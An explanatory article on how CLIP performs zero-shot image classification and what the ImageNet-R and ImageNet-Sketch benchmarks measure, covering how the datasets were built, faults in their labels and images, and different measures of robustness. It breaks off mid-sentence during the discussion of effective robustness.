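# Zero-shot CLIP classifiers on artworks and sketches: what ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch measure

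## How a zero-shot image classifier works

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. Through the 2010s, researchers usually built classifiers by supervised training, in which people labelled a large collection of pictures and an algorithm adjusted a neural network until its answers agreed with the labels. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned instead from pictures paired with the text that accompanied them on the web. It classifies a new picture by comparing it with class names written out in words. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on labelled examples of the classes it has to tell apart. Researchers use two test sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, to measure how well it classifies images such as paintings, toys and pencil drawings. Both take their classes from ImageNet, an older collection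 of photographs.

### ImageNet and its photographs-only rule

Work on ImageNet began in 2007. *Large Scale Visual Recognition* (Deng, 2012) describes it as a collection of 14 million images in about 22,000 categories, each matching an entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts. Most people now use the name for a smaller set that the organisers of a yearly recognition contest drew from it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training photographs (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers keep private. Each photograph has one label. Some classes are more specific than others, with 120 separate dog breeds alongside general classes such as radiator.

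To fill a category, the ImageNet team looked up its WordNet synonyms on several image search engines, in English and in translation. Only about one result in ten showed the right object, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a grid of images with the definition of one category and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked the images that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, with more workers for hard categories such as Burmese cat than for easy ones such as cat. Workers decided only whether the object was in each image, and did not choose among the 1,000 classes.

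The workers also had to reject anything that was not a photograph. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) quotes the instruction as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) copied this instruction when they collected a new test set by the same procedure. A few classes include images that break the rule, such as triceratops, which can't be photographed alive. But a network trained on ImageNet mostly learns what things look like in photographs. It can therefore recognise many dogs by the texture of their fur, which a pencil drawing lacks. People, by contrast, recognise scenes in line drawings about as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

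### Two encoders and a matching task

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. To cover as many visual subjects as possible, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

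The model has an image encoder, which turns a picture's pixels into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which does the same for a piece of text. The text encoder is a Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. A learned matrix for each encoder then converts its vector to a common length, 512 numbers in the smaller models, so that pictures and sentences become points in one shared space. Both encoders start from random values and are trained jointly so that a picture and its caption end up close to each other in that space.

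Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to write each picture's caption word for word. It learned slowly because people attach many kinds of text to the same picture, which makes the exact words hard to predict. Training a model to predict only which whole caption goes with which picture was much more efficient. In each training step, the model receives a batch of *N* picture-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every picture with every caption, giving an *N* × *N* table with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training raises the similarities of the true pairs and lowers the rest. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step also included more than a billion wrong pairings.

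Radford and colleagues present the training objective as a few lines of code. As a formula it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2}\left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j}}\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which training minimizes, and $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The vector $u_i$ comes from the *i*-th picture and $v_j$ from the *j*-th caption, both scaled to length 1. Their product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them, or cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). The positive number $\alpha$ is the logit scale, a multiplier learned during training. Many texts use its inverse, the temperature $\tau = 1/\alpha$.

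In the first sum, each fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true caption for a given picture, out of all the captions in the batch. In the second, it is the probability of the true picture for a given caption, out of all the pictures in the batch. The loss is symmetric because it averages the two directions. If the model gave every pairing the same similarity, each fraction would be 1/32,768 and the loss would be the natural logarithm of 32,768, about 10.4. Perfect matching would bring the loss close to zero.

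The scale $\alpha$ is needed because cosines lie between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, even a perfect model, with cosine 1 for the true caption and −1 for all the others, would give the true caption a probability of only about 0.02% in a batch of this size. Multiplying the cosines by a larger $\alpha$ increases the effect of small differences between them on the probabilities. CLIP began training with a temperature of 0.07, a scale of about 14, and its developers capped the scale at 100 because training became unstable beyond that.

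### From class names to a classifier

After training, the same machinery works for any list of classes that someone can write down. A user puts each class name into a sentence, the prompt template, for instance "a photo of a {class}". The text encoder turns every sentence into a vector, and dividing by its length gives one unit vector $w_k$ for each class *k*. The image encoder produces a unit vector $u$ for the picture in the same way. The classifier takes the cosine similarity of $u$ with each $w_k$, multiplies it by the learned scale, and applies the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

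$$p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha\,u\cdot w_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{\alpha\,u\cdot w_m}}$$

$K$ is the number of classes on the list, and $p_k$ is the probability of class *k*. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability. The formula is the first fraction of the training loss, with class sentences in place of captions. Radford and colleagues point out that each training step is also a classification problem, with 32,768 classes described in words and one example of each.

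To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the list has three classes, dog, cat and strawberry, and the scale is 100. The similarities below, for a photograph of a dog and a pencil drawing of the same dog, are invented.

| Class sentence | Photograph: similarity | Photograph: probability | Drawing: similarity | Drawing: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 88.1% | 0.22 | 26.9% |
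| a photo of a cat | 0.25 | 11.9% | 0.23 | 73.1% |
| a photo of a strawberry | 0.18 | 0.01% | 0.14 | 0.01% |

For the photograph, the scaled similarities are 27, 25 and 18. Raising *e* to each and dividing by the total gives dog a probability of 88.1%. Without the scale, the probabilities would be roughly 35%, 34% and 32%, in the same order but nearly equal. The drawing is less similar to all three sentences, but if each similarity had fallen by the same 0.05, the probabilities would not have changed. The invented classifier misclassifies the drawing because the similarity for dog fell further than the one for cat, which changed their order. A template that begins "a photo of" is also untrue of a drawing, and the template's wording affects the score.

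The formula gives probabilities only for the classes on the list, so a picture of a teapot would still be classified as a dog, a cat or a strawberry. The class vectors depend only on the text, so the user can compute them once and reuse them for every picture as the weights of an ordinary linear classifier. To change the task, the user writes a new list of classes.

Because a zero-shot classifier is built from class names, ambiguous names can cause errors. ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) single out this case in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* as a problem for models such as CLIP. The same name in the same template gives the same vector, so the classifier cannot tell the two classes apart. A network trained on labelled photographs avoids this problem because its classes are represented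 by numbers. The remedy for CLIP is to use a more specific name.

In computer vision, "zero-shot" used to mean recognising categories that a model had never encountered. Radford and colleagues use it more broadly, for performance on a dataset the model did not train on. CLIP had certainly encountered dogs in training, for example. Its developers even added every WordNet concept missing from their 500,000 search queries, and ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet. But CLIP was never trained on ImageNet's own labelled photographs to sort images into its 1,000 classes.

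### The models and their names

Much of the literature compares a handful of image encoders, whose names partly describe their architecture. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. The name can mean either the standard network, which has about 25 million adjustable numbers that researchers train on ImageNet labels, or the modified version that serves as the image encoder of one CLIP model, which tables often abbreviate to RN50. The two share a basic design but learned from different data and different training signals.

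A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In a name such as ViT-B/16, the letter after the hyphen gives the size of the network (B for base, L for large) and the number after the slash gives the side of a patch in pixels. Smaller patches mean more patches per image, so the model captures finer detail but needs more computation.

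| CLIP image encoder | Layers | Patches in a 224 × 224 pixel image | Length of the shared vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | none | 1,024 |
| ViT-B/32 | 12 | 49 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 196 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 256 | 768 |

Radford and colleagues also trained a version of ViT-L/14 for one extra pass through the data on images of 336 × 336 pixels. They found it the best of their models, and results they label just "CLIP" normally come from it.

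### Top-1 accuracy and distribution shift

The usual score for a classifier is its top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which its first choice is the correct class. For a test set $S$ of images $x$ with labels $y$, and a classifier $f$,

$$\mathrm{accuracy}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of images and $\mathbb{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. The invented classifier above, with the photograph right and the drawing wrong, has a top-1 accuracy of 50% on its two pictures. Papers sometimes add top-5 accuracy, which gives credit if the correct class is anywhere among the first five choices. Most figures for ImageNet refer to the 50,000 validation photographs, since the labels of the final test set are secret. Chance plays a small part at this size: Recht and colleagues calculate that even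 10,000 images pin down an accuracy to within about one percentage point.

Top-1 accuracy counts any answer that differs from the label as an error, even if the answer correctly describes the image. Kisel and colleagues estimate that between 15% and 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class. One picture labeled "computer mouse" includes a keyboard, a monitor, a desk and a printer, but a classifier that answers "desk" gets no credit. Some classes also overlap in meaning, such as "laptop" and "notebook". These faults, which come from workers checking the images one category at a time, limit the accuracy that even a perfect observer could reach.

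A test score is only useful if it predicts how the classifier will do on other images. The standard assumption is that training images, test images and future images all come from one source, or distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. Recht and colleagues separate it from other reasons why accuracy might change between an old test set $S$ and a new one $S'$. Write $L$ for the error rate, which is 1 minus the accuracy, and let $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ be the distributions behind the two sets. Then, with the terms arranged so that a harder new test gives a positive total,

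$$L_{S'}-L_S=(L_{S'}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})+(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{\mathcal{D}})+(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_S)$$

The first bracket is the random variation from sampling the new images. The last is the advantage a model gains when its developers have tuned it, over years, on the old test set. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which arises because the new images are of a different kind. This gap is hard to avoid altogether. Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could and still found its distribution very difficult to reproduce.

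Researchers distinguish synthetic shifts, which they make by altering existing images with effects such as blur or noise, from natural shifts, which come from collecting new images elsewhere. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are natural shifts. They differ by design from what a network trained on ImageNet has seen, because ImageNet's annotators removed drawings. For CLIP, it is much less clear how large the shift is, or whether there is one. Its 400 million image-text pairs were collected with variety in mind, and Radford and colleagues think they probably include a good deal of creative work. They also caution that a zero-shot model can still benefit from misleading patterns that occur in both its training data and the test.

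## How ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were built

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R consist of the kinds of pictures that ImageNet's annotators had to reject. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R has paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of those classes, including drawings copied from ImageNet-Sketch. Both teams found their images through web searches and then removed bad results by hand. Those searches caused several faults in the two sets, and later audits have found more faults.

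### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test a training method that discourages networks from judging an image by its small patches. They wanted drawings that anyone could use to test an unmodified ImageNet classifier, but existing collections had too few classes. The sketches in one popular benchmark covered seven classes, the Sketchy database covered 125 and Quick, Draw! covered 345.

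To build ImageNet-Sketch, Wang et al. searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each of the 1,000 classes, with the colour filter set to black and white, and collected 100 results per class. They then deleted irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes by hand. They aimed for 50 drawings per class, the same number as in ImageNet's validation set. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach that number.

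Some other robustness tests alter the validation photographs. Wang and colleagues instead collected new images, as Recht and colleagues did to replicate ImageNet, but Wang's group wanted images well outside what a network had trained on. None of the drawings corresponds to a particular photograph. A researcher can therefore compare a model's accuracy on drawings of dogs with its accuracy on photographs of dogs, but can't check whether the model fails on a drawing of the same dog it recognised in a photograph.

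### Why the released set has 50,889 images

Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 50,889 images but also gives 50 per class. The true average is therefore almost 51.

ImageNet-Sketch seems to have had more than 50,000 images from the start. Wang and colleagues tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and a version they had trained further with their own method. AlexNet classified 6,123 drawings correctly, including 5,025 that the modified network also got right and 1,098 that it got wrong. AlexNet's reported accuracy was 12.04%, which implies a test set of about 50,855 images. The modified network got 6,642 right, or 13.06%, which implies about 50,860. With exactly 50,000 images, AlexNet's accuracy would have been 12.25%.

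The 50,000 figure seems to be the planned size, and manual cleaning probably left some classes with slightly more than 50 drawings. Rounding in the percentages doesn't fully explain the remaining gap of about 30 images, so the released files may differ slightly from the ones Wang and colleagues tested. The extra images make up less than 2% of the set and hardly affect results.

### ImageNet-R

The R in ImageNet-R stands for renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr. Their searches combined the name of a class with a word for a style or medium, as in "lighthouse cartoon". The styles and media included paintings, cartoons, line drawings, graffiti, tattoos, embroidery, toys, sculptures, origami, plush and plastic figures, and video game images. The label gives only the class, so the correct answer for a lighthouse cartoon is "lighthouse".

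The images then went through two rounds of checks. First, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers used a modified version of Recht and colleagues' interface to select the search results that showed the object. Graduate students then checked that each remaining image had the right label and did not deserve several, a check that ImageNet's photographs never had.

Hendrycks and colleagues limited ImageNet-R to 200 classes for several reasons. Artists depict some objects much more often than others, so renditions of strawberries were easier to find than renditions of radiators. They also left out classes such as triceratops, for which ImageNet itself already had many renditions. Some classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, are too similar for an annotator to tell apart once an artist has simplified them. Finally, they wanted the classes to be different enough that a wrong answer would be a blatant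 mistake.

Of the 200 classes that Hendrycks and colleagues list, 112 are animals, including 31 dog breeds. Dogs therefore make up 15.5% of the classes, compared with 12% in ImageNet as a whole. Some pairs on the list are still hard to separate, such as toy poodle and standard poodle, or whippet and Italian greyhound. A cartoon of a whippet may not contain enough detail for anyone to tell it from an Italian greyhound, so at least some errors on ImageNet-R are less blatant than its makers intended.

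### Drawings that appear in both sets

ImageNet-R also includes the drawings from ImageNet-Sketch for its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out horizontally mirrored duplicates, pitch-black pictures, and the entire "pirate ship" class, which they say was incorrectly collected. The mistake probably happened because ImageNet's name for that class begins with "pirate", and a search for "sketch of pirate" would mostly have found people. Pirate ship is still one of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, with images from other sources.

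At about 51 drawings per class, the other 199 classes could have supplied at most around 10,000 drawings, a third of ImageNet-R, and the actual number must be lower because of the exclusions. Because the datasets share these drawings, their scores aren't independent. Suppose the shared drawings make up a quarter of ImageNet-R, and a new model classifies 8 percentage points more of them correctly but does no better on paintings, toys or tattoos. Its ImageNet-R accuracy would still rise by 2 points. Someone who saw both scores go up might conclude that the model had improved on two kinds of images, when it had only improved on drawings. An average of the two scores, which some papers report, counts the shared drawings twice.

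### What changes besides texture

Hendrycks and colleagues describe ImageNet-R's images as having textures and local image statistics unlike those in ImageNet. Much else also changes, and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch differ from photographs in different ways.

| | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | mostly full colour | black and white | mostly colour, plus the copied drawings |
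| Background | the scene around the object | often blank paper | anything from blank paper to skin, cloth or a room |
| Line | no drawn lines | outlines and shading | outlines in cartoons and many tattoos, few or none in sculptures and toys |
| Proportions | those of the real object | often altered by the artist | often altered, strongly in cartoons and plush toys |
| Classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200, more than half of them animals |

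A network may recognise some ImageNet classes, such as lemons and Granny Smith apples, by colour alone. ImageNet-Sketch removes colour by design. In experiments on a smaller benchmark, where only the sketches lacked colour, Wang and colleagues argued that a model tested on those sketches has to do without colour, which it can usually pick up from a small part of an image.

Backgrounds can also matter. A photograph of a scuba diver usually shows a lot of blue water, but a drawing may show only the diver. In ImageNet-R the surroundings can mislead a classifier, since a scorpion tattoo is on somebody's arm and a plush lobster may lie on a bed.

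Artists also change the objects themselves. Sangkloy and colleagues (2016), who built *The Sketchy Database* from people's hand drawings of photographed objects, give examples such as an elephant with oversized ears, a spider with a smile and animals with stick-figure limbs. People usually understand such drawings, but a network that relied entirely on shape could fail on them because the shape is wrong. So even a large drop in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R doesn't by itself show that a network depends on surface texture.

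### Repeated images and doubtful labels

The flipped and rotated copies in ImageNet-Sketch make it look larger than it is. A network will usually give the same answer to a drawing and its mirror image, so a class with 25 different drawings and 25 mirror images provides little more evidence than the 25 drawings alone. With 50 images in a class, each error lowers accuracy on that class by 2 points, and an error on a duplicated drawing will often lower it by 4. The copies are concentrated in the classes for which Google returned few good drawings, so the scores for those classes are the least reliable.

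Both sets also inherit ImageNet's classes. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation photographs. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. Those wrong labels don't carry over to ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, whose images are new. But Volkov and colleagues point out that the makers of such test sets adopted the classes without re-examining them, including classes that overlap or mean nearly the same thing. This is likely a bigger problem for ImageNet-Sketch, which keeps all 1,000 classes, than for ImageNet-R, which uses 200 hand-picked ones.

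Volkov and colleagues also found that ImageNet's class names often misdescribe the photographs filed under them. Wang and colleagues searched by name to build ImageNet-Sketch, so for these classes the drawings match the name, while a network trained on ImageNet has learned what the photographs show. A zero-shot classifier also starts from the name, so it may have an advantage on these classes that is unrelated to how well it recognizes drawings. The size of this effect is unclear, and it presumably concerns a minority of classes.

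*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch. It audits ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a CLIP model misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops. The images come from seven ImageNet-style test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch. One annotator judged 200 images from the sources other than ImageNet itself, without seeing any model's answers. The annotator could decide on 143 of them, and found that 34% of the sketches had a wrong label.

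The 34% figure doesn't apply to all of ImageNet-Sketch, because selecting images that a model gets wrong also selects images where the model is right and the label is wrong. When Guo applied the same selection rule to ImageNet's validation photographs, the share of wrong labels rose from 11.1% to 53.6%. The rate across all of ImageNet-Sketch is probably far below 34%. For the selected sketches, however, 34% may be too low, because the annotator missed 4 of 14 known errors in a control test. The finding suggests that a substantial share of CLIP's most persistent errors on sketches are label errors, and that its measured accuracy is somewhat too low.

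### Photographs among the renditions

Both sets also contain some ordinary photographs. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues hand-sorted 1,000 images from each of several test sets into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Images that preserve fine texture count as natural even if they are blurry, watermarked or have a fake background, and so do realistic computer renderings. Images with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. Tattoos with a lot of visible hand or back are ambiguous, as are sculptures surrounded by real objects.

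They also trained classifiers to do the sorting automatically, so that they could estimate the make-up of whole datasets and produce cleaned versions.

| | ImageNet validation set | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images, of 1,000 sorted by hand | 934 | 22 | 49 |
| Renditions, of 1,000 | 16 | 859 | 937 |
| Ambiguous, of 1,000 | 50 | 119 | 14 |
| Natural images in the whole set, by classifier | 89.1% | 9.75% | 3.69% |
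| Images in the cleaned version | 17,864 | 15,847 | 34,564 |
| Share of the original kept | 36% | 53% | 68% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues list ImageNet-R among the test sets with considerable contamination, meaning that at least 5% of its images are of the wrong kind. They base this on classifiers, which put the share of natural images in ImageNet-R at 9.75%. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images, they found only 2.2%, and more than twice that share in ImageNet-Sketch. Sampling chance can't explain the gap between the two estimates for ImageNet-R. The hand count seems more reliable, because one of the two classifiers recognised only about three quarters of ImageNet-R's renditions as renditions. Hand labels are not perfect either. When two more people sorted 3,000 images from the web, the majority label matched the first annotator's 93% of the time.

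Hendrycks and colleagues would not consider most of the 119 ambiguous images in ImageNet-R mistakes. They deliberately searched for tattoos and sculptures, and a photograph of a tattoo nearly always shows some skin. A photograph of a scorpion tattoo is a good test of whether a model can recognise a depicted scorpion, but a poor test of whether it can cope with images that contain no natural texture.

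To make the cleaned versions, Mayilvahanan and colleagues set a high confidence threshold for the classifiers, aiming for 98% correct decisions on a validation sample of web images. This excluded many good images. The classifier for renditions accepted only 60% of the ImageNet-R images that the annotator had labelled as renditions, and 71% of those in ImageNet-Sketch. The cleaned ImageNet-R still covers all 200 classes, while the cleaned ImageNet-Sketch has lost nine of its 1,000.

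The cleaned sets suit the experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who retrained CLIP without renditions and needed a test free of photographs, but they are less suitable as general replacements for the original sets. The classifiers used for cleaning are adapted CLIP models, so the remaining images are the ones most clearly identifiable as renditions from CLIP's own features. A model can score differently on a cleaned set than on the original because the photographs are gone, or because thousands of less typical renditions are gone too. The cleaning also filters images only by style, so wrong labels, flipped copies and overlap between the two sets can remain.

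### How well people do

Most test sets of this kind have no human scores for comparison, but Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected some for ImageNet-Sketch as part of a larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Seven people each classified 800 of the drawings in a darkened laboratory. Each drawing appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and the observer then clicked on one of 16 broad categories such as dog, chair or airplane. Before the test, the observers practised on undistorted images and named all 16 categories aloud to rule out misunderstandings about the words.

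Geirhos and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 17 sets of unusual images and compared people with 52 models. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets. People were more robust on the other five, which included sketches. The comparison included only one CLIP model, the relatively small ViT-B/32, so it doesn't show whether people still do better than the strongest CLIP-style models.

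The human scores also can't serve as a target for the accuracies that papers usually report on ImageNet-Sketch, which come from a choice among 1,000 classes. Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories because most people don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds. To compare the models with people, they averaged each model's probabilities over the ImageNet classes in each category, 227 classes in all. Someone who recognises every drawing of a dog but doesn't know the breeds would get all the dogs right on that test but do badly on them in the full one. The observers might have scored higher, though, if they had seen each image for longer than 200 milliseconds.

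They also compared which drawings people and models got wrong. They measured error consistency, the extent to which two observers are right and wrong on the same images beyond what chance would produce. On the sketches, most models made errors similar to each other's, whatever their architecture, but different from people's. CLIP and a network trained on 940 million images were among the few exceptions, with errors closer to human errors than those of the standard networks. Models that were more accurate on sketches also tended to make mistakes more like people's.

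ImageNet-R was not among the 17 sets, and no comparable human test of it seems to exist. People can probably recognise most of its images, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only those in which both crowd workers and graduate students agreed that the object was there. But they were confirming a name taken from the image search, which is easier than choosing one name out of 200.

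## How the loss of accuracy is calculated

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies 92.1% of photographs correctly but only 36.1% of renditions when both tests use the same 200 classes. Researchers measure this loss in several ways. The simplest is to subtract one accuracy from the other, and the most elaborate is to compare the model with a curve fitted to results from dozens of other models. These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so any claim that CLIP loses little accuracy on sketches or paintings depends partly on the measure used.

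### Subtracting one accuracy from the other

Write $A$ for a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs and $B$ for its accuracy on the shifted test set. The plain difference, or gap, is

$$G=A-B$$

Hendrycks and colleagues report error rates instead of accuracies, but the gap is the same either way. Their ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of ImageNet-R, a gap of 56.0 percentage points.

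The 7.9% error rate was measured on the matched class subset, the ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-200. A ResNet-50 does much worse on all 1,000 classes, with 76.1% accuracy in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). Subtracting the ImageNet-R accuracy from that figure would give a gap of 40 points, 16 too few. The 200-class task is easier mainly because it has fewer similar names to confuse, such as those of dog breeds.

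With CLIP, the same mistake makes a loss look like a gain. "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" reports that the best CLIP model, ViT-L/14 at 336 × 336 pixels, scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 88.9% on ImageNet-R. The smaller ViT-B/16 scores about 68% and 78%. Both models score higher on ImageNet-R's paintings and plush toys than on ImageNet's photographs because they choose among only 200 names for ImageNet-R, compared with 1,000 for ImageNet.

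The true drop is CLIP's accuracy on the matched photographs minus its accuracy on ImageNet-R. Since no accuracy can exceed 100%, the drop is at most about 22 points for ViT-B/16. For the larger model it is at most 11.1 points, far below 56. ResNet-50 allows a rough estimate for the larger model, because the two have almost the same accuracy on the full 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 reaches 92.1% on the matched subset. If the larger model gained as much from the shorter list of classes, it would also score about 92% there, and its drop on ImageNet-R would be about 3 points. It may gain more than ResNet-50 does, which would make the drop larger.

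ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so ordinary ImageNet accuracy is the right comparison. The same CLIP model scores 60.2% on the sketches, a drop of 16.0 points.

A classifier needs class names that match the dataset's, as well as the right number of classes. CLIP's developers tested it on seven shifted datasets, one of which, YouTube-BB, consists of video frames with broad classes such as "person". ImageNet has no such class, so earlier researchers had counted a prediction of baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver as "person". When CLIP's developers gave the model YouTube-BB's own class names, its accuracy on that dataset rose by 26.9 points. The same change made no difference on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, which use ImageNet's own classes.

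### How a worse classifier can have a smaller gap

A classifier that guesses at random among 200 classes gets 0.5% of photographs and 0.5% of renditions right, so its gap is zero. Some training methods can also reduce a network's gap a little while lowering its accuracy. One is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with tiny changes computed to cause as many errors as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a version that changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255.

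The table converts their error rates into accuracies on the 200 matched classes. The last column is each network's accuracy on ImageNet-R divided by its accuracy on photographs.

| Network | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Gap in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 | 39.2% |
| with self-attention | 93.0% | 36.8% | 56.2 | 39.6% |
| with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 | 41.9% |
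| with style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 | 45.6% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 | 50.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 | 44.3% |

Adversarial training gives the smallest gap in the table but also the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-R. Compared with the ordinary ResNet-50, the adversarially trained network is 17.2 points less accurate on photographs and 4.7 points less accurate on renditions, so its gap is 12.5 points smaller.

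The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has a slightly larger gap than the adversarially trained one, but its accuracy on ImageNet-R is 15.4 percentage points higher. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through another neural network whose internal computations it randomly alters. AugMix combines simple edits, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of tones. Together they leave accuracy on photographs almost unchanged, so the gap shrinks almost entirely because the network recognizes renditions better.

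Adding self-attention layers, which help a network relate distant parts of an image, has the opposite effect. The network improves on both tests, but its gap grows from 56.0 to 56.2 points because it improves slightly more on photographs. The ImageNet validation set has only about 10,000 photographs of these classes, so a change of 0.2 points could easily be chance. Still, the gap is a poor guide for choosing a model because it can grow even when a model improves on both tests.

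### The share of accuracy that a model keeps

Dividing the two accuracies, instead of subtracting them, gives the fraction of the original performance that remains:

$$Q=\frac{B}{A}$$

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) use this quotient in *Interpreting CLIP* to compare CLIP models with networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They average accuracy over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three other shifted sets, then divide by ImageNet accuracy. The networks trained on labels typically lose more than half of their accuracy, while zero-shot CLIP models keep the largest share of theirs for every type of image encoder.

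Both accuracies in the quotient must also be measured on the same classes. Dividing the best CLIP model's 88.9% on ImageNet-R by its 76.2% on 1,000-class ImageNet gives 117%, which would mean that the model lost no accuracy. Three of the five sets that Crabbé and colleagues average have 200 classes or fewer in common with ImageNet. If they divide by 1,000-class accuracy, their quotient is too high for every model. This affects their ranking of models less, because a shorter list of classes raises every model's accuracy.

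Low accuracy on photographs can raise the ratio of the two accuracies, just as it can shrink the difference between them. The adversarially trained network keeps 41.9% of its accuracy on photographs, against 39.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50, although it is worse on both tests. A classifier that guesses at random keeps 100%, because it is equally accurate on both.

The quotient also tends to be higher for models that are more accurate on photographs. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50 with the same kind of training on the same photographs, keeps 44.3% of its accuracy. Any network that gets better at ImageNet might show such a rise. To tell whether a model handles renditions unusually well, a researcher needs to compare it with an ordinary network that has the same accuracy on photographs.

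### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues designed a measure for this purpose. They begin with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Its lead might be due entirely to being a better classifier in general.

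They call the amount by which a model beats the expected accuracy its effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=B(f)-\beta(A(f))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $A(f)$ is its accuracy on the standard test, and $B(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted-test accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. For ImageNet-R, $A(f)$ is calculated only on the standard-test classes that ImageNet-R also includes.

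To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, ranging from AlexNet to much newer networks, all trained on the usual ImageNet photographs without any method aimed at robustness. On a plot of shifted accuracy against standard accuracy, these models lie close to a line once both axes use the logit scale. The logit of an accuracy $x$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 92.1% has 2.46 and 99% has 4.60. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, adds 0.70. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best straight-line fits in practice.

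The expected accuracy then follows from a slope $w$ and an intercept $b$:

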